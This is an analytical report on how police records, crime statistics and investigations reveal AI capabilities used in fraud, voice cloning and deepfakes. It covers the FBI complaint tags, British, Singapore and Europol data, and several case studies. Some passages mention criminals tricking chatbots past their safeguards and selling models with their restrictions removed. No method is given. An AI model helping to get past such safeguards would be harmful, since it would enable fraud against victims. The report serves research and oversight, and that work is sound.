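# Police and criminal enforcement as a channel for detecting dangerous AI capabilities

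## What does it mean to detect an AI capability through police work?

Criminals use artificial intelligence (AI) for much the same things as everyone else, such as writing and translating messages, making pictures and imitating voices. When a victim reports a crime or an officer seizes a suspect's phone, the police may obtain evidence of what an AI system did outside the laboratory when used by someone who meant harm. Developers and governments mostly learn about AI systems through capability evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, run by its developer, a government institute or an outside group. These tests can take place before any harm occurs, but the conditions are artificial and the testers only simulate criminal use. Police files contain evidence from real crimes, but the police usually get it after somebody has lost money.

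Which kind of evidence matters more depends on the risk. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates the evidence on criminal misuse as strong, because fraud and cyberattacks have produced many recorded incidents, whereas the evidence on catastrophic risks comes mainly from capability evaluations and expert judgement. Police information is patchy even on fraud, where it should be at its best. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-enabled crimes remain limited, partly because embarrassed victims stay silent. In *AI crime* (2026), written for the United Nations' crime research institute, the criminologist Marie-Helen Maras says "we don't really know" how pervasive such crime is, because no standard categories or reporting mechanisms exist worldwide.

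### Capability, access, use and harm

Take the statement that criminals clone voices to defraud grandparents. It packs together four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

A capability is something an AI system can do, whether or not anyone has yet used it to do harm. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) treats a capability as value neutral, with risk coming from what a person intends and does with it. Researchers can establish a capability in the laboratory without any crime taking place. In *Artificial Intelligence Crime*, King, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) called crime by means of AI "theoretically feasible" based on published experiments in automating fraud. In a study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker in 80% of cases.

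Whether criminals can get the tool is a separate question, because a test of an unreleased model does not show what is on sale. *Grandparents top AI swindlers' list* (Cao, 2026) quotes a Beijing lawyer who says that voice cloning takes little expertise and that plenty of software is available online. Police can establish that a particular suspect had such software by finding it on the suspect's computer.

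The next claim is that an AI-enabled crime took place, meaning an offence in which a person used an AI system to carry out at least one step. Police records ought to be most valuable for this claim, because an investigator's job is to establish who did what.

A bank withdrawal is easy to document, but showing that AI caused the loss is much harder. Fraudsters posed as grandchildren long before they could clone voices, and the trick needs little technology. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Canadian Man is the Sixth and Final Defendant Sentenced* (2025) describes a scheme in which callers at Canadian call centres convinced elderly people in Kentucky and elsewhere that a relative had an emergency. To attribute a loss like this to AI, investigators would need to establish what a cloned voice added to a story that might have persuaded a frightened listener without it.

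The technical term for that addition is uplift, meaning how much better, faster or cheaper a person does a task with AI than with the other tools available. Organisations use the word inconsistently, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives three examples. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The British government's AI institute applies the word to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model. The paper's preferred method is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the AI and researchers compare the results.

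A police file has no such comparison group. Wang Bin, a senior judge at China's Supreme People's Court, told Cao that scams with cloned faces and voices succeed more often than traditional ones. He may well be right, but the article gives no figures, and a proper comparison would need data on failed calls of both kinds, most of which go unreported.

A good police record can prove use, sometimes access, and the size of a loss. It proves capability only in that whatever happened must have been possible. It cannot show the most a system could do, and it contains nothing about capabilities that no criminal has tried to use.

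### Crimes with, against and by AI

Criminologists classify crimes involving AI by the role it plays. *Artificial intelligence and crime* (Hayward and Maas, 2021) distinguishes crimes with AI, in which a person uses it as a tool, from crimes against AI, in which the system is the target, and crimes by AI, in which the system itself carries out the unlawful act. *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) gives corrupting training data as an example of a crime against AI, and an AI agent that bought illegal goods online as an example of a crime by AI. Campedelli considers crimes with AI arguably the most common, and they are the main subject of what follows.

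Crimes with AI also suit police methods best. Tong (2025), in *The New Actor*, argues that they keep the structure of older cybercrime, in which a person intends the crime, profits from it and answers for it in court. Detectives can look for that person in the ordinary way. The categories overlap, though. A fraudster who tricks a chatbot into dropping its safeguards and writing a script to use on victims has arguably attacked the system as well as used it.

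An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, and an AI incident database is a structured public or official collection of such events. A cloned-voice call that a grandmother recognises as fake is both an attempted crime and an incident, since it nearly caused harm. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice may cause an incident even if no one has committed an offence.

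### A cloned-voice call from victim to publication

On 28 April 2025, a woman named Ding in the Chinese city of Huangshi answered the phone and heard what sounded like her grandson crying. He said he had hurt a classmate and needed cash to settle the matter. A man named Wu came to her door, put the "grandson" on the phone again, and left with 20,000 yuan (about $2,750). Two other grandmothers in the city lost the same amount that day. *“耳听为虚” AI拟声骗局已让多名老人上当受骗* (Chen, 2025), a report for the state broadcaster CCTV, describes these AI voice scams in enough detail to show where knowledge about the AI entered the case and where it was lost.

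The sound of the call is the best evidence of what the software could do, and it is the first to be lost. Unless someone records the call, only a memory of it remains after the victim hangs up. Chen mentions no recording. All three women were certain that they had heard their own grandsons, and they discovered the fraud only when they spoke to the grandsons afterwards.

The next step is the complaint, in which a victim can describe a voice but can hardly name the program behind it. In the United States, the complaint might go to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which tags complaints that mention AI as "AI-related" for tracking purposes. These tags miss cases where the victim doesn't suspect AI and include cases where the victim mistakes a talented human mimic for AI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) acknowledges that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved.

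Triage, the sorting of complaints, can lose evidence of AI use or strengthen it. Analysts at the FBI centre review complaints "as appropriate" and give each a single crime type and an adjusted loss. They file a grandparent scam under confidence and romance fraud, and they can apply either label without asking which AI product was involved. The Huangshi police did something more useful when they linked the three complaints, because three women independently recognising a grandson's voice is better evidence of cloning than one.

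The joint investigation led to Wu because he had collected the cash each time. A friend had found him the job, which paid at least 1,500 yuan a day. He left the money in out-of-the-way spots and could not say who picked it up, and the callers were abroad. American cases can also end with the courier. The man in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Grandparent Scammer Sentenced to Federal Prison* had travelled from state to state collecting cash. Couriers are the easiest people for the police to catch because they have to turn up in person, but they are also likely to know the least about the callers.

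Wu went to five addresses that day and collected money at three. This gives a rough success rate, which a study of uplift needs, but Chen does not explain why the other two attempts failed or whether those residents also heard a cloned voice.

Most of what an evaluator would want to know comes, if at all, from searches of callers' devices. A laptop may hold the cloning software, audio files, account names and receipts, which together can identify the product and version used to clone a voice. Chen's account includes no such device. Arrests within the group itself offer a better chance of finding this evidence. Enikos' *To ελληνικό FBI «ξεσκέπασε» AI απάτη-«μαμούθ»* (2026) reported two such arrests in September 2026, when Greek police said they had broken up an organisation that cloned the voices of victims' relatives and took more than €1 million.

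With an account name, investigators can seek the user's records from the provider, the company that runs the AI service, through legal process (a warrant, subpoena or court order). A provider may also have made a referral, a report to the police on its own initiative. The provider's logs might show what the user asked for and when. But investigators must first know which company to ask, and there may be none, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such models as a particular obstacle to tracing content to its maker.

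Once someone is charged, the AI is largely irrelevant to the case. The court convicted Wu of fraud because he knew that others were deceiving people and collected the money anyway. A prosecutor can prove this without knowing how the callers produced the voice. Charges against people who make or sell cloning tools are an exception, because those cases are mainly about the tool. Wang told Cao that Chinese courts punish these people too.

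At trial, the court did find that AI had been used, but on weak grounds. Xiang Shuqing, the judge in charge of the court's criminal division, explained that the callers had posed as the grandsons, that the grandsons had made no such calls, and that the court therefore believed the fraudsters had used AI voice imitation. But the real grandson never makes the call in a grandparent scam, even when the caller is a person who sobs into the phone and relies on the victim's panic. The women's recognition of the voices is a better argument that AI was used.

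The court also found that the AI could hold a conversation in real time. For an evaluator, this is the most interesting finding in the case, but it is ambiguous. It could refer to software that changes a live caller's voice or to a model that composes and speaks the replies itself. These are very different capabilities, and the second would let one gang run many calls at once. The reported findings don't make clear which one the court meant. Wu had no reason to seek clarification, because his guilt did not depend on the answer.

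Chen's report of December 2025 included the judge's reasoning, so viewers could see that the cloning was an inference. Cao's English account of April 2026 stated it as fact and attributed it to "cutting-edge artificial intelligence". Neither account adds evidence of cloning or names a tool.

### Complaint data, case evidence and threat assessments

The same call can thus appear in police information of very different quality. Complaint data are reports filed by victims, which no investigator has yet checked. Their strength is that they cover a wide range of cases, and the FBI centre receives almost 3,000 complaints a day. Police get them quickly, sometimes within hours, but the public learns of them slowly. The centre published its totals for 2025 only in April 2026, when PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* reported them.

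Case evidence is what investigators establish from seized devices, company records, interviews and court proceedings. Investigators and prosecutors have checked it, and sometimes a defence lawyer and a judge have too, but mainly on the points that decide guilt. Gathering and checking it takes months or years. Wu was convicted in November 2025, about seven months after the calls, in a simple case against a man who had shown his face to the victims. Those months are part of the detection lag, the time between the first harmful use of a capability and when a given channel records it. The full lag is longer, because criminals had already cloned voices elsewhere before the Huangshi case.

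Police threat assessments are analysts' judgements of what criminals are doing or will soon do, based on complaints, cases, intelligence and other people's research. Colleagues inside the agency check them, but outsiders can rarely see the evidence behind them. They can give early warning. Tong cites an FBI warning from 2024, before Ding received the call, that described criminals using AI-generated audio to impersonate victims' relatives. But these assessments often mix what has happened with what might happen. In the FBI's 2025 report, a passage headed "How AI Could Be Used in Frauds/Scams" gives a general description of voice cloning alongside actual losses from "distress" calls, without counting how many of those calls were confirmed to use a cloned voice.

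### Other ways of finding a capability

Police forces share the work of detecting AI capabilities with several other groups. The UK AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes evaluations that formally measure how far a model can "uplift criminal activity", and exercises in which specialists act as criminals. AI providers monitor their own users, and journalists find victims and read court files. Security firms study attacks and the underground market, where sellers have reason to exaggerate. Maras notes reports from 2023 that AI tools built for criminals had limited abilities, and says only that their 2025 successors "purportedly" overcame those limits.

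| Channel | Best evidence it offers | Main weakness | Typical timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | What a known model can do under controlled conditions | Little about what criminals actually do | Can precede release |
| Provider monitoring | What users asked a particular system to do | Blind to rival services and privately run models; often cannot see the victim | During use or soon after |
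| Security firms | Tools on sale and traces of attacks | Sellers exaggerate; customers are not typical victims | Days to months |
| Journalists | Individual cases, told in detail | Often depend on what police or victims believe | Days to years |
| Police | Real offenders, victims and losses | The AI tool often stays unidentified | Hours for a complaint, months or years for a verdict |

The channels also reuse one another's reports, which makes it easy to count one observation twice. *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice* (Cole, 2026) reported in October 2026 that, according to police, scammers had imitated a particular sheriff. If an incident database lists the article and a threat assessment cites the database, all three documents rest on whatever the police knew about that voice when they spoke to the press.

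## What do crime statistics say about AI, and how far can they be trusted?

Police forces have only recently begun to count crimes that involve AI. In its report on 2025, the FBI for the first time gave totals for complaints that its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) had tagged as AI-related. The centre tagged 22,364 of its 1,008,597 complaints, or 2.2%. These accounted for $893 million of the $20.877 billion in reported losses, or 4.3%. The FBI did not use the tag in 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend yet.

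The average tagged complaint reported a loss of about $39,900, nearly twice the overall average of $20,700. Most of the difference comes from the mix of crimes, because investment fraud involves large sums and accounts for 71% of the tagged losses. The difference therefore does not show that AI doubles what a fraudster can take. Within investment fraud, the average loss was about $145,000 for tagged complaints and $118,500 for all complaints. Outside it, the averages were about $14,500 and $13,100. The remaining gaps of 22% and 11% could also have causes other than AI. For example, people who lose more may write longer complaints and so be more likely to mention AI.

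| Crime type | All complaints | AI-tagged | Tagged share of complaints | Tagged share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Harassment and stalking | 21,557 | 763 | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| Employment fraud | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 | 0.8% | 0.9% |
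| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | 16 | 0.4% | 0% |

The order of the table probably depends a lot on what victims can see. Someone who falls for a fake investment may have watched a doctored video of a celebrity or read that an AI would do the trading. In business email compromise, where criminals trick a company into wiring money, the victim sees an ordinary-looking email. The FBI warns that chatbots can quickly write such emails in the style of a chief executive, yet only 135 victims of this fraud filed complaints that received the AI tag. Ransomware victims see locked files and a demand for payment, and cannot tell whether the attackers used AI to help with their code. So a low share in these rows is weak evidence that criminals rarely use AI for these crimes.

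The centre tagged 2.7% of complaints from people under 18 but only 1.6% of those from people aged 60 or over. Criminals may use AI more often against teenagers, or teenagers may be quicker to suspect it, and the totals fit either explanation.

### What earns a complaint the tag

The FBI's definition covers any complaint whose information "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", whether or not a criminal used AI. A complaint about a bogus fund that claims to trade with AI would qualify even if the people behind it used only a website and a telephone. Read literally, the definition would also cover a complaint from someone who mentions asking a chatbot whether an offer was genuine.

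The FBI does not publish how many of the 4,356 tagged investment complaints are of this kind. This is the most important gap in the figures because investment fraud accounts for most of the money lost. The FBI also does not explain whether an analyst applies the tag after reading the complaint or a program searches for keywords.

Other descriptions of the data are less cautious than the definition. Elsewhere in the same report, the FBI writes of email scams "involving AI" and romance scams with a "likely AI-nexus". iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* describes the $632 million in tagged investment losses as "confirmed to be AI-assisted fraud", though nobody had confirmed it.

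Every complaint gets exactly one crime type, so the counts for each type should add up to the total. For AI-tagged complaints, the listed types add up to only 13,496, which leaves 8,868 complaints, or 40%, unaccounted for. For complaints of all kinds, the listed types add up to 768,452, which leaves out 24%.

The likely explanation is in a state table that IC3 publishes separately, whose totals match the FBI's figures for Alabama. It has a category, "No Lead Value", that the national table omits. With that category's 1,128 complaints included, Alabama's crime types add up to 9,934, compared with 9,936 in the national report. The FBI does not define the term, but it presumably marks complaints that give investigators nothing to pursue.

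If "No Lead Value" complaints also fill the national gap, AI-tagged complaints are much more likely than others to give investigators nothing to pursue. The number worth investigating for evidence of AI capabilities would then be closer to 13,500 than 22,000. But this category can't explain the whole gap, because its complaints in the state table include no losses, while about $95 million of AI-tagged losses nationally also falls outside the listed types.

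### How tagging errors distort the count

A short calculation shows how much it matters when the tag misses AI cases or lands on others.

Let p be the true share of complaints that involve AI-enabled crime, and q the share with the tag. Let s be the chance that a true AI case gets the tag, and f the chance that any other case gets it. The tagged complaints are then a mixture of the two groups:

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

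Solving for the true share gives:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It works only if s is larger than f, meaning that an AI case is more likely to be tagged than a non-AI case. The FBI has published neither rate, so the values of s and f below are illustrative. In each row, q is the FBI's 2.2%.

| Chance that an AI case gets the tag (s) | Chance that another case gets it (f) | True AI share (p) | AI cases among all complaints | Share of tags that are wrong |
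|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 18% | about 182,000 | 18% |
| 50% | 1% | 2.5% | about 25,000 | 44% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.5% | about 4,600 | 90% |

So the same 22,364 tags are compatible with AI playing a part in nearly a fifth of complaints or in one out of 200. Even a low rate of false tags can greatly inflate the count, because there are so many complaints. A rate of 1% would produce almost 10,000 false tags. If f reached 2.2%, so that about one in 45 complaints without any criminal use of AI happened to mention it, false tags alone would explain the entire count.

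People often read the FBI's $893 million figure as a minimum. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a trade-press article, calls it "a floor, not a ceiling". This is true if the losses in missed cases exceed the losses in cases tagged by mistake. That may well be so, but it is an assumption about s and f, and in the last row of the table the corresponding claim about the number of complaints is false.

The FBI's argument for an undercount is also weaker than it looks. The bureau compares the $632 million in investment losses tagged as AI-related with the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud overall, and infers from the gap that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. But the gap would be the same if most investment fraudsters did not use AI. Listening tests in which people mistake cloned voices for real ones support the FBI's conclusion better, since a victim who cannot hear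 the difference has no reason to mention AI.

To measure the two error rates, the FBI would have to investigate a random sample of complaints, with and without the tag, far enough to establish whether a criminal used AI in each case. The untagged complaints would matter most because they include the missed cases, but investigators have the least reason to look at them. Even after investigation, some answers would rest on inference, as in the Huangshi case.

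### Victims who never file a complaint

Correcting the tag can't recover crimes that victims don't report. The number of these crimes is usually a guess, but the FBI was able to measure under-reporting for the Hive ransomware group because it got inside the group's infrastructure and could see whom it had attacked. Only about 20% of the victims had reported to law enforcement, according to a passage quoted in Crime in America's *Are FBI Crime Statistics Reliable?*. This is an unusually good measurement, but it can't simply be applied to fraud, because a ransomware victim has different reasons for staying silent than a grandmother who handed cash to a stranger.

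The Consumer Federation of America has tried to estimate losses including those that go unreported. A summary in beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) gives 2025 losses of $148.2 billion for all online scams and crimes, including $80.7 billion involving cryptocurrency, and $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud. Each figure is about seven times the FBI's, so the AI estimate appears to be the FBI's $893 million scaled up by a general multiplier. It would be right only if victims of AI-enabled fraud report as often as other victims and errors in tagging complaints as AI-related cancel out. The summary also describes the $6.3 billion as an addition to the other losses, although the FBI's total already includes the AI-tagged complaints.

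Figures collected from police forces do not supply the missing data. The National Academies' *Cybercrime Classification and Measurement* (2025) explains that the FBI's Uniform Crime Reporting Program depends mainly on voluntary contributions from thousands of state and local agencies. Those agencies can report only the offences they know about.

### Counts from Britain and Singapore

The City of London Police, Britain's national lead force for fraud, counts reports in which victims identified AI as a factor. These rose 395%, from 193 in the financial year 2024–25 to 956 in 2025–26, and the losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. The figures cover England, Wales and Northern Ireland, according to Sims in *City of London Police issues inaugural Report Fraud Annual Assessment*.

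This definition is somewhat tighter than the FBI's, since AI has to be a factor in the crime and not just mentioned in the complaint, but it still depends on what victims believe. Even with no change in the true number of AI-enabled frauds, the count would have risen fivefold if victims had become five times as likely to recognise AI, or to blame it.

The last few months of the 2025–26 figures came through a new reporting system. Report Fraud replaced Action Fraud in December 2025, and City of London Police's *Report Fraud launches* (2026) announced its full public launch the following month. In a related series, reports of investment fraud rose by 31% in 2025, and City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026) cautions that more fraud is not the only cause. Some of the rise in AI reports is probably real, but 395% is not a credible growth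 rate for the crime.

A comparison with the United States shows how much the figures depend on definitions. American victims filed 72,984 complaints about investment fraud in 2025 and British victims filed 34,673, a ratio of about two to one. For complaints involving AI, the ratio is 23 to one, with 22,364 against 956. The periods differ by three months, which is too little to explain the gap. Fraudsters who target Americans are unlikely to use AI that much more than those who target the British, since both often work from the same foreign call centres. A more likely explanation is that the FBI tags any complaint that mentions AI, while the British count requires the victim to point to it.

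Both counts are also tiny compared with the amount of fraud. EC1 Echo's *Londoners disproportionately targeted by online fraudsters* (2026) puts fraud in England and Wales at four million incidents in the year to September 2025. That total appears to come from the national crime survey, which also counts unreported offences. The 956 reports amount to about one for every 4,200 incidents.

The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* records 37,308 scam cases in 2025, down 27.6% from the year before, with losses down 17.9% to S$913.1 million. The fall continued in the first half of 2026, for which Xinhua's *Singapore Scam, Cybercrime Cases Fall 17.9 Pct In H1* (2026) reports 16,821 scam cases and losses of S$410.6 million.

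The Singapore Police Force sorts its ten scam types of most concern by the story the victim hears, such as a job offer, a call from a "friend" or a demand from a government official. None of the ten depends on whether the scammer used AI. A call using a friend's cloned voice would be counted as a fake friend call, so these categories cannot show whether the use of AI rose or fell.

But the amount of fraud in a country is a poor gauge of AI capability, because it also depends on many other things. American losses rose by 26% in 2025 while Singapore's fell, even though AI systems improved everywhere during these 18 months and criminals targeting either country could get much the same tools. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) credits partnerships and enforcement, including directives that require Apple, Google and Meta to combat impersonation scams,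 though these measures may not explain the whole decline.

### What Europol judges and what it counts

Europol, the European Union's police agency, takes almost the opposite approach to the FBI. Its annual assessment of organised crime on the internet, *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), makes many claims about criminal use of AI but gives no count of AI-enabled crimes.

Europol makes fairly specific claims about generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or sound. It says fraud networks based outside the EU use these systems to tailor their stories quickly to European victims, pose as bank helpdesks or police officers, and make fake messages from company bosses more realistic. It also says call-centre workers read scripts that a model has written, and criminals get help with their code. Europol describes dark-web trade in language models that sellers have built without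 the usual restrictions or altered to remove them.

Europol's most interesting claim for an evaluator is that fraud centres increasingly use voice chatbots to screen potential victims "at industrial volume" before a human takes over. If Europol is right, criminals already routinely use programs that can hold a telephone conversation on their own, a capability that the court's findings in Huangshi left unclear. But the agency does not name a product, estimate the number of calls or report how often the bots fool anyone.

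Europol is less consistent about agentic AI, meaning systems that can plan and carry out operations on their own. In its chapter on fraud, it says the use of such systems "remains a developing driver for crime". In its outlook for the coming years, it says criminals "have already begun" to use agents that can run entire criminal workflows with little or no human involvement. Both statements could be true if a few groups have started and most have not. An evaluator would very much want to know about those few groups, but the assessment describes no case of an agent running a fraud from start to finish.

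Europol's AI figures come from individual investigations. In one, police identified 273 suspects and arrested 25 people in 2025 over a subscription service that sold AI-generated images of child sexual abuse to customers in 29 countries. The case is solid evidence that such material exists and that people will pay for it, but it does not show how common the material is. Europol says elsewhere that AI tools have "multiplied" the volume of abuse material online, without giving a volume for any date.

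Europol says its data are mainly qualitative and centre on intelligence from major investigations it supported in 2025, along with material from member states and partners. These cases are not a random sample of crime, because someone had already judged them large enough to involve Europol. Some of the AI evidence is also second-hand. Europol cites "industry intelligence" for the claim that criminals often rely on public chatbots with their safeguards broken, and a security company's article for the dark-web models.

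Europol has evidence from the criminals' side that the FBI's complaint centre mostly lacks. Investigators who seize a server may find scripts and tools that victims never see. This probably explains why the two sources seem to disagree about ransomware. Europol lists AI tools for assembling code as one of the things that help ransomware groups change their operations quickly, while the FBI tagged 16 ransomware complaints as involving AI and recorded no losses from them. Europol is the better guide to whether criminals use AI for a given purpose, but neither source shows how often they do.

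### Spread, scale and new abilities

Counts like the FBI's are most useful for showing that a known kind of crime has spread. The American complaints that mention AI cover every crime type on the list and come from children as well as pensioners, which a handful of press reports about cloned voices could not show. The counts also give a rough sense of scale, though the range of possible estimates is very wide.

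Later editions may be more useful than the first. As AI becomes more familiar, victims will mention it more often, so the total will probably rise even if criminals don't use AI more. Differences between crime types are harder to attribute to growing public awareness. If the tagged share of government impersonation jumped from 0.8% to 5% in a year while investment fraud stayed at 6%, it would be worth asking what new tools impersonators had acquired. This comparison would require the FBI to keep its definition and tagging method the same from year to year.

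Even a jump like that would not show what caused it. The tag doesn't record the product or version used, and it covers cloned voices, emails written by chatbots and funds with "AI" in their names. Banks' reports of suspicious transactions are narrower, and some carry a specific marker for deepfakes. If criminals first used an AI ability in January 2025, those cases would have entered the published total in April 2026, without being separated from the others under the tag.

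Complaints can reveal new criminal tools when victims have information that identifies them. The FBI identified 63 new ransomware variants through IC3 in 2025. Ransomware gangs want to be paid, so they usually leave a note with the group's name, which the victim can include in the complaint. Complaints about voice-cloning scams may not identify the software, because the caller has no reason to tell the victim what it was.

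## What have investigations of fraud, impersonation and manipulation shown about AI capabilities?

Victims can rarely tell what software produced a fake voice, but investigators can seize a suspect's phone and demand records from companies. The fullest public account of such an investigation is the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a recorded call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, urging them to "save" their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had arranged the calls. The *Forfeiture Order* sets out nearly every kind of evidence that can tie an offence to an AI tool.

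### Tying an offence to an AI tool

Messages between the people involved were the best evidence. Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance, a street magician who knew AI software, at 8:57 on the morning of 20 January. The magician emailed back two versions of the recording at 10:13. Investigators obtained these emails by subpoena, and the FCC could tell from them who had ordered the fake and that the recording was ready about 76 minutes after Kramer sent the script.

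A suspect's chat history with an AI model, found on a seized phone, can be even better evidence because it contains the user's requests and the model's answers. But a saved answer does not prove that the suspect used it on anyone, and suspects delete evidence. Kramer, for example, asked the magician to delete their emails.

Payment trails mostly corroborate other evidence. Kramer's father sent the magician $150 through a payment app, which fits the emails but gives no information about the software. A payment to a voice-cloning company would point to a product and an account but not to a particular recording, and there would be no payment to trace if the tool were free.

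The provider's logs are the most reliable way to establish which model a suspect used, and sometimes which version. But they don't last, and Europol complains that data are often gone by the time investigators ask for them. A single provider's logs may also record only part of a suspect's activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes users who appeared to combine several models, including a probably Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other systems.

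An offender who runs an open-weight model privately leaves no such log, because no company receives the prompts or output. If police can't find the computer, or the offender has wiped it, police have only what reached the victim.

The security company Pindrop examined the Biden recording and concluded that a speech engine made by Eleven Labs had generated it. In naming Eleven Labs, the FCC cites this analysis and an NBC News report based on the magician's account, but not Eleven Labs' own records. The identification is strong because the two sources agree, but they exist only because someone kept the audio and the magician talked. A forensic match identifies at most a product, and an examiner can only match audio to systems whose output is available for comparison.

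Confessions are most reliable where they harm the speaker and fit the documents. Kramer told investigators that he wrote the script and included "malarkey" because it was Biden's catchphrase, and the emails support his account of his role. He also claimed that he wanted to prompt AI regulation, but this is harder to check and flatters him. He had not operated the software, so he could say little about the technology except that the magician worked fast.

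### A video meeting in Hong Kong

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup sent criminals about HK$200 million ($25.6 million) after a video meeting with a fake chief financial officer. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the criminals used deepfakes (synthetic or altered recordings of real people) of the officer and other senior managers.

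*LCQ9*, the Hong Kong government's written answer to a legislator in June 2024, reports that the police believed the fraudsters had made the video beforehand from public clips of the officer and never interacted with the employee during the meeting. The fake officer gave instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext and continued by instant message. If so, the case does not show that AI could already impersonate someone in a live video conversation.

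People carried out most of the fraud themselves. They sent the phishing email that set up the meeting and kept the deception going afterwards, while the employee made 15 transfers to five accounts within a week. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that they also held "one-to-one" video conferences with staff. This is hard to reconcile with the police view unless those calls were recordings too. If any were live, the case would show a far more demanding capability.

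The conclusion that the criminals used AI is an inference from the meeting and the public clips. Arup agreed, confirming that they had used fake voices and images, according to the University of Hong Kong's *UK engineering firm Arup falls victim to £20m deepfake scam*. But in June 2024 the police were still investigating and had not named a tool.

In a second case that May, a fraudster posing as a finance chief took nearly HK$4 million from a trading company. The meeting lasted almost half an hour, and the police again believed that the fraudster had played altered public videos. If they are right, two employees at different companies mistook a recording for a live meeting, and the software needed to be much less capable than one might infer from the sums lost.

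The police also already knew that software could fake a face. In August 2023 they had arrested nine people suspected of using a face-swapping program to apply for loans under stolen identities.

### Voice messages from officials and a streamer

In May 2025 the FBI warned that criminals had been impersonating senior American officials in texts and AI-generated voice messages since April. By December it had found activity going back to at least 2023 (*Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign*, 2025), so the impersonation had begun at least 16 months before the May warning.

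The voice plays a small part in this scheme. The criminals usually make contact by text and quickly move the conversation to an encrypted app. There they discuss subjects the target knows well, such as trade policy, or suggest a possible meeting with the president. They have asked for passport copies, money transfers, introductions and codes that give access to the target's contact list.

The FBI gives no total for losses and does not explain how it knows that the voices are synthetic. It can check this more easily than the police in Huangshi could, because a voice message stays on the victim's phone.

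A Florida man, David Sanchez, also used a voice message to defraud the organisers of a cryptocurrency project, who wanted an endorsement from a popular streamer known as N3ON. Sanchez posed as both the streamer and his representative, created accounts to match and signed agreements in the streamer's name. He then sent an AI-generated recording of "N3ON" confirming that he would take part. The organisers transferred about $260,000 in cryptocurrency. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026) announced his sentence in November 2026.

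The recording was used to confirm an identity, so some uplift is plausible. But the organisers had already seen the accounts and the contracts, and nobody can say whether they would have paid without the recording. Sanchez pleaded guilty to money laundering and aggravated identity theft, so prosecutors never had to prove at trial how he made the recording, and the announcement does not name a voice tool.

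### Romance and investment scams

*Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026), an Associated Press investigation, describes how Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man trafficked to a scam centre in Myanmar, posed online as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman called Ella. He had four days to make each victim fall in love. Records he smuggled out show that he used software built on American companies' AI models to target some 50,000 people from at least 17 countries in one month.

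That is about 1,600 people a day, and he said he often chatted with more than 100 at the same time. No one could write all those messages by hand, so this is the strongest sign of uplift in any of these cases. It isn't proof, because "targeted" may mean that a person received one message, and ordinary bulk-messaging software could send thousands of those without AI. Settling the question would require comparing how many people replied, kept talking and paid, for workers with and without the software.

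Police have seized equipment that might contain such figures. In October 2024, Hong Kong police announced the arrest of 27 people over an alleged deepfake romance and investment scam with losses above HK$360 million, according to RTHK's *Syndicate used deepfake to defraud through romance* (2024). The Standard reported that officers seized more than 100 phones and a large amount of computer equipment from a centre that also trained the scammers. A few months later, police arrested 31 members of another syndicate, which had taken more than HK$34 million. Ma's *Hong Kong police arrest 31 over deepfakes used to scam victims* describes the syndicate's use of both deepfakes and photos of attractive people found online.

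Police usually announce arrest totals and losses, which don't show which programs the scammers used or what happened in each conversation. By the time of the first raid, the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime had already identified more than ten sellers offering deepfake software to criminal groups in Southeast Asia, according to The Record.

Providers have the opposite problem. They can identify the model but often can't see the money involved. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. Its staff typed some prompts into ChatGPT by hand and ran an automated chatbot. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another Cambodian operation, which the company found after a lead from WhatsApp. The operation used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams and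 for impersonating the police.

Scam networks use AI models largely for routine office work. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) lists scripts and translation among the uses it found in networks probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Ordinary use had already shown that any capable chatbot can translate personal messages, so finding scammers doing the same reveals no new capability.

### Blackmail with a fake video

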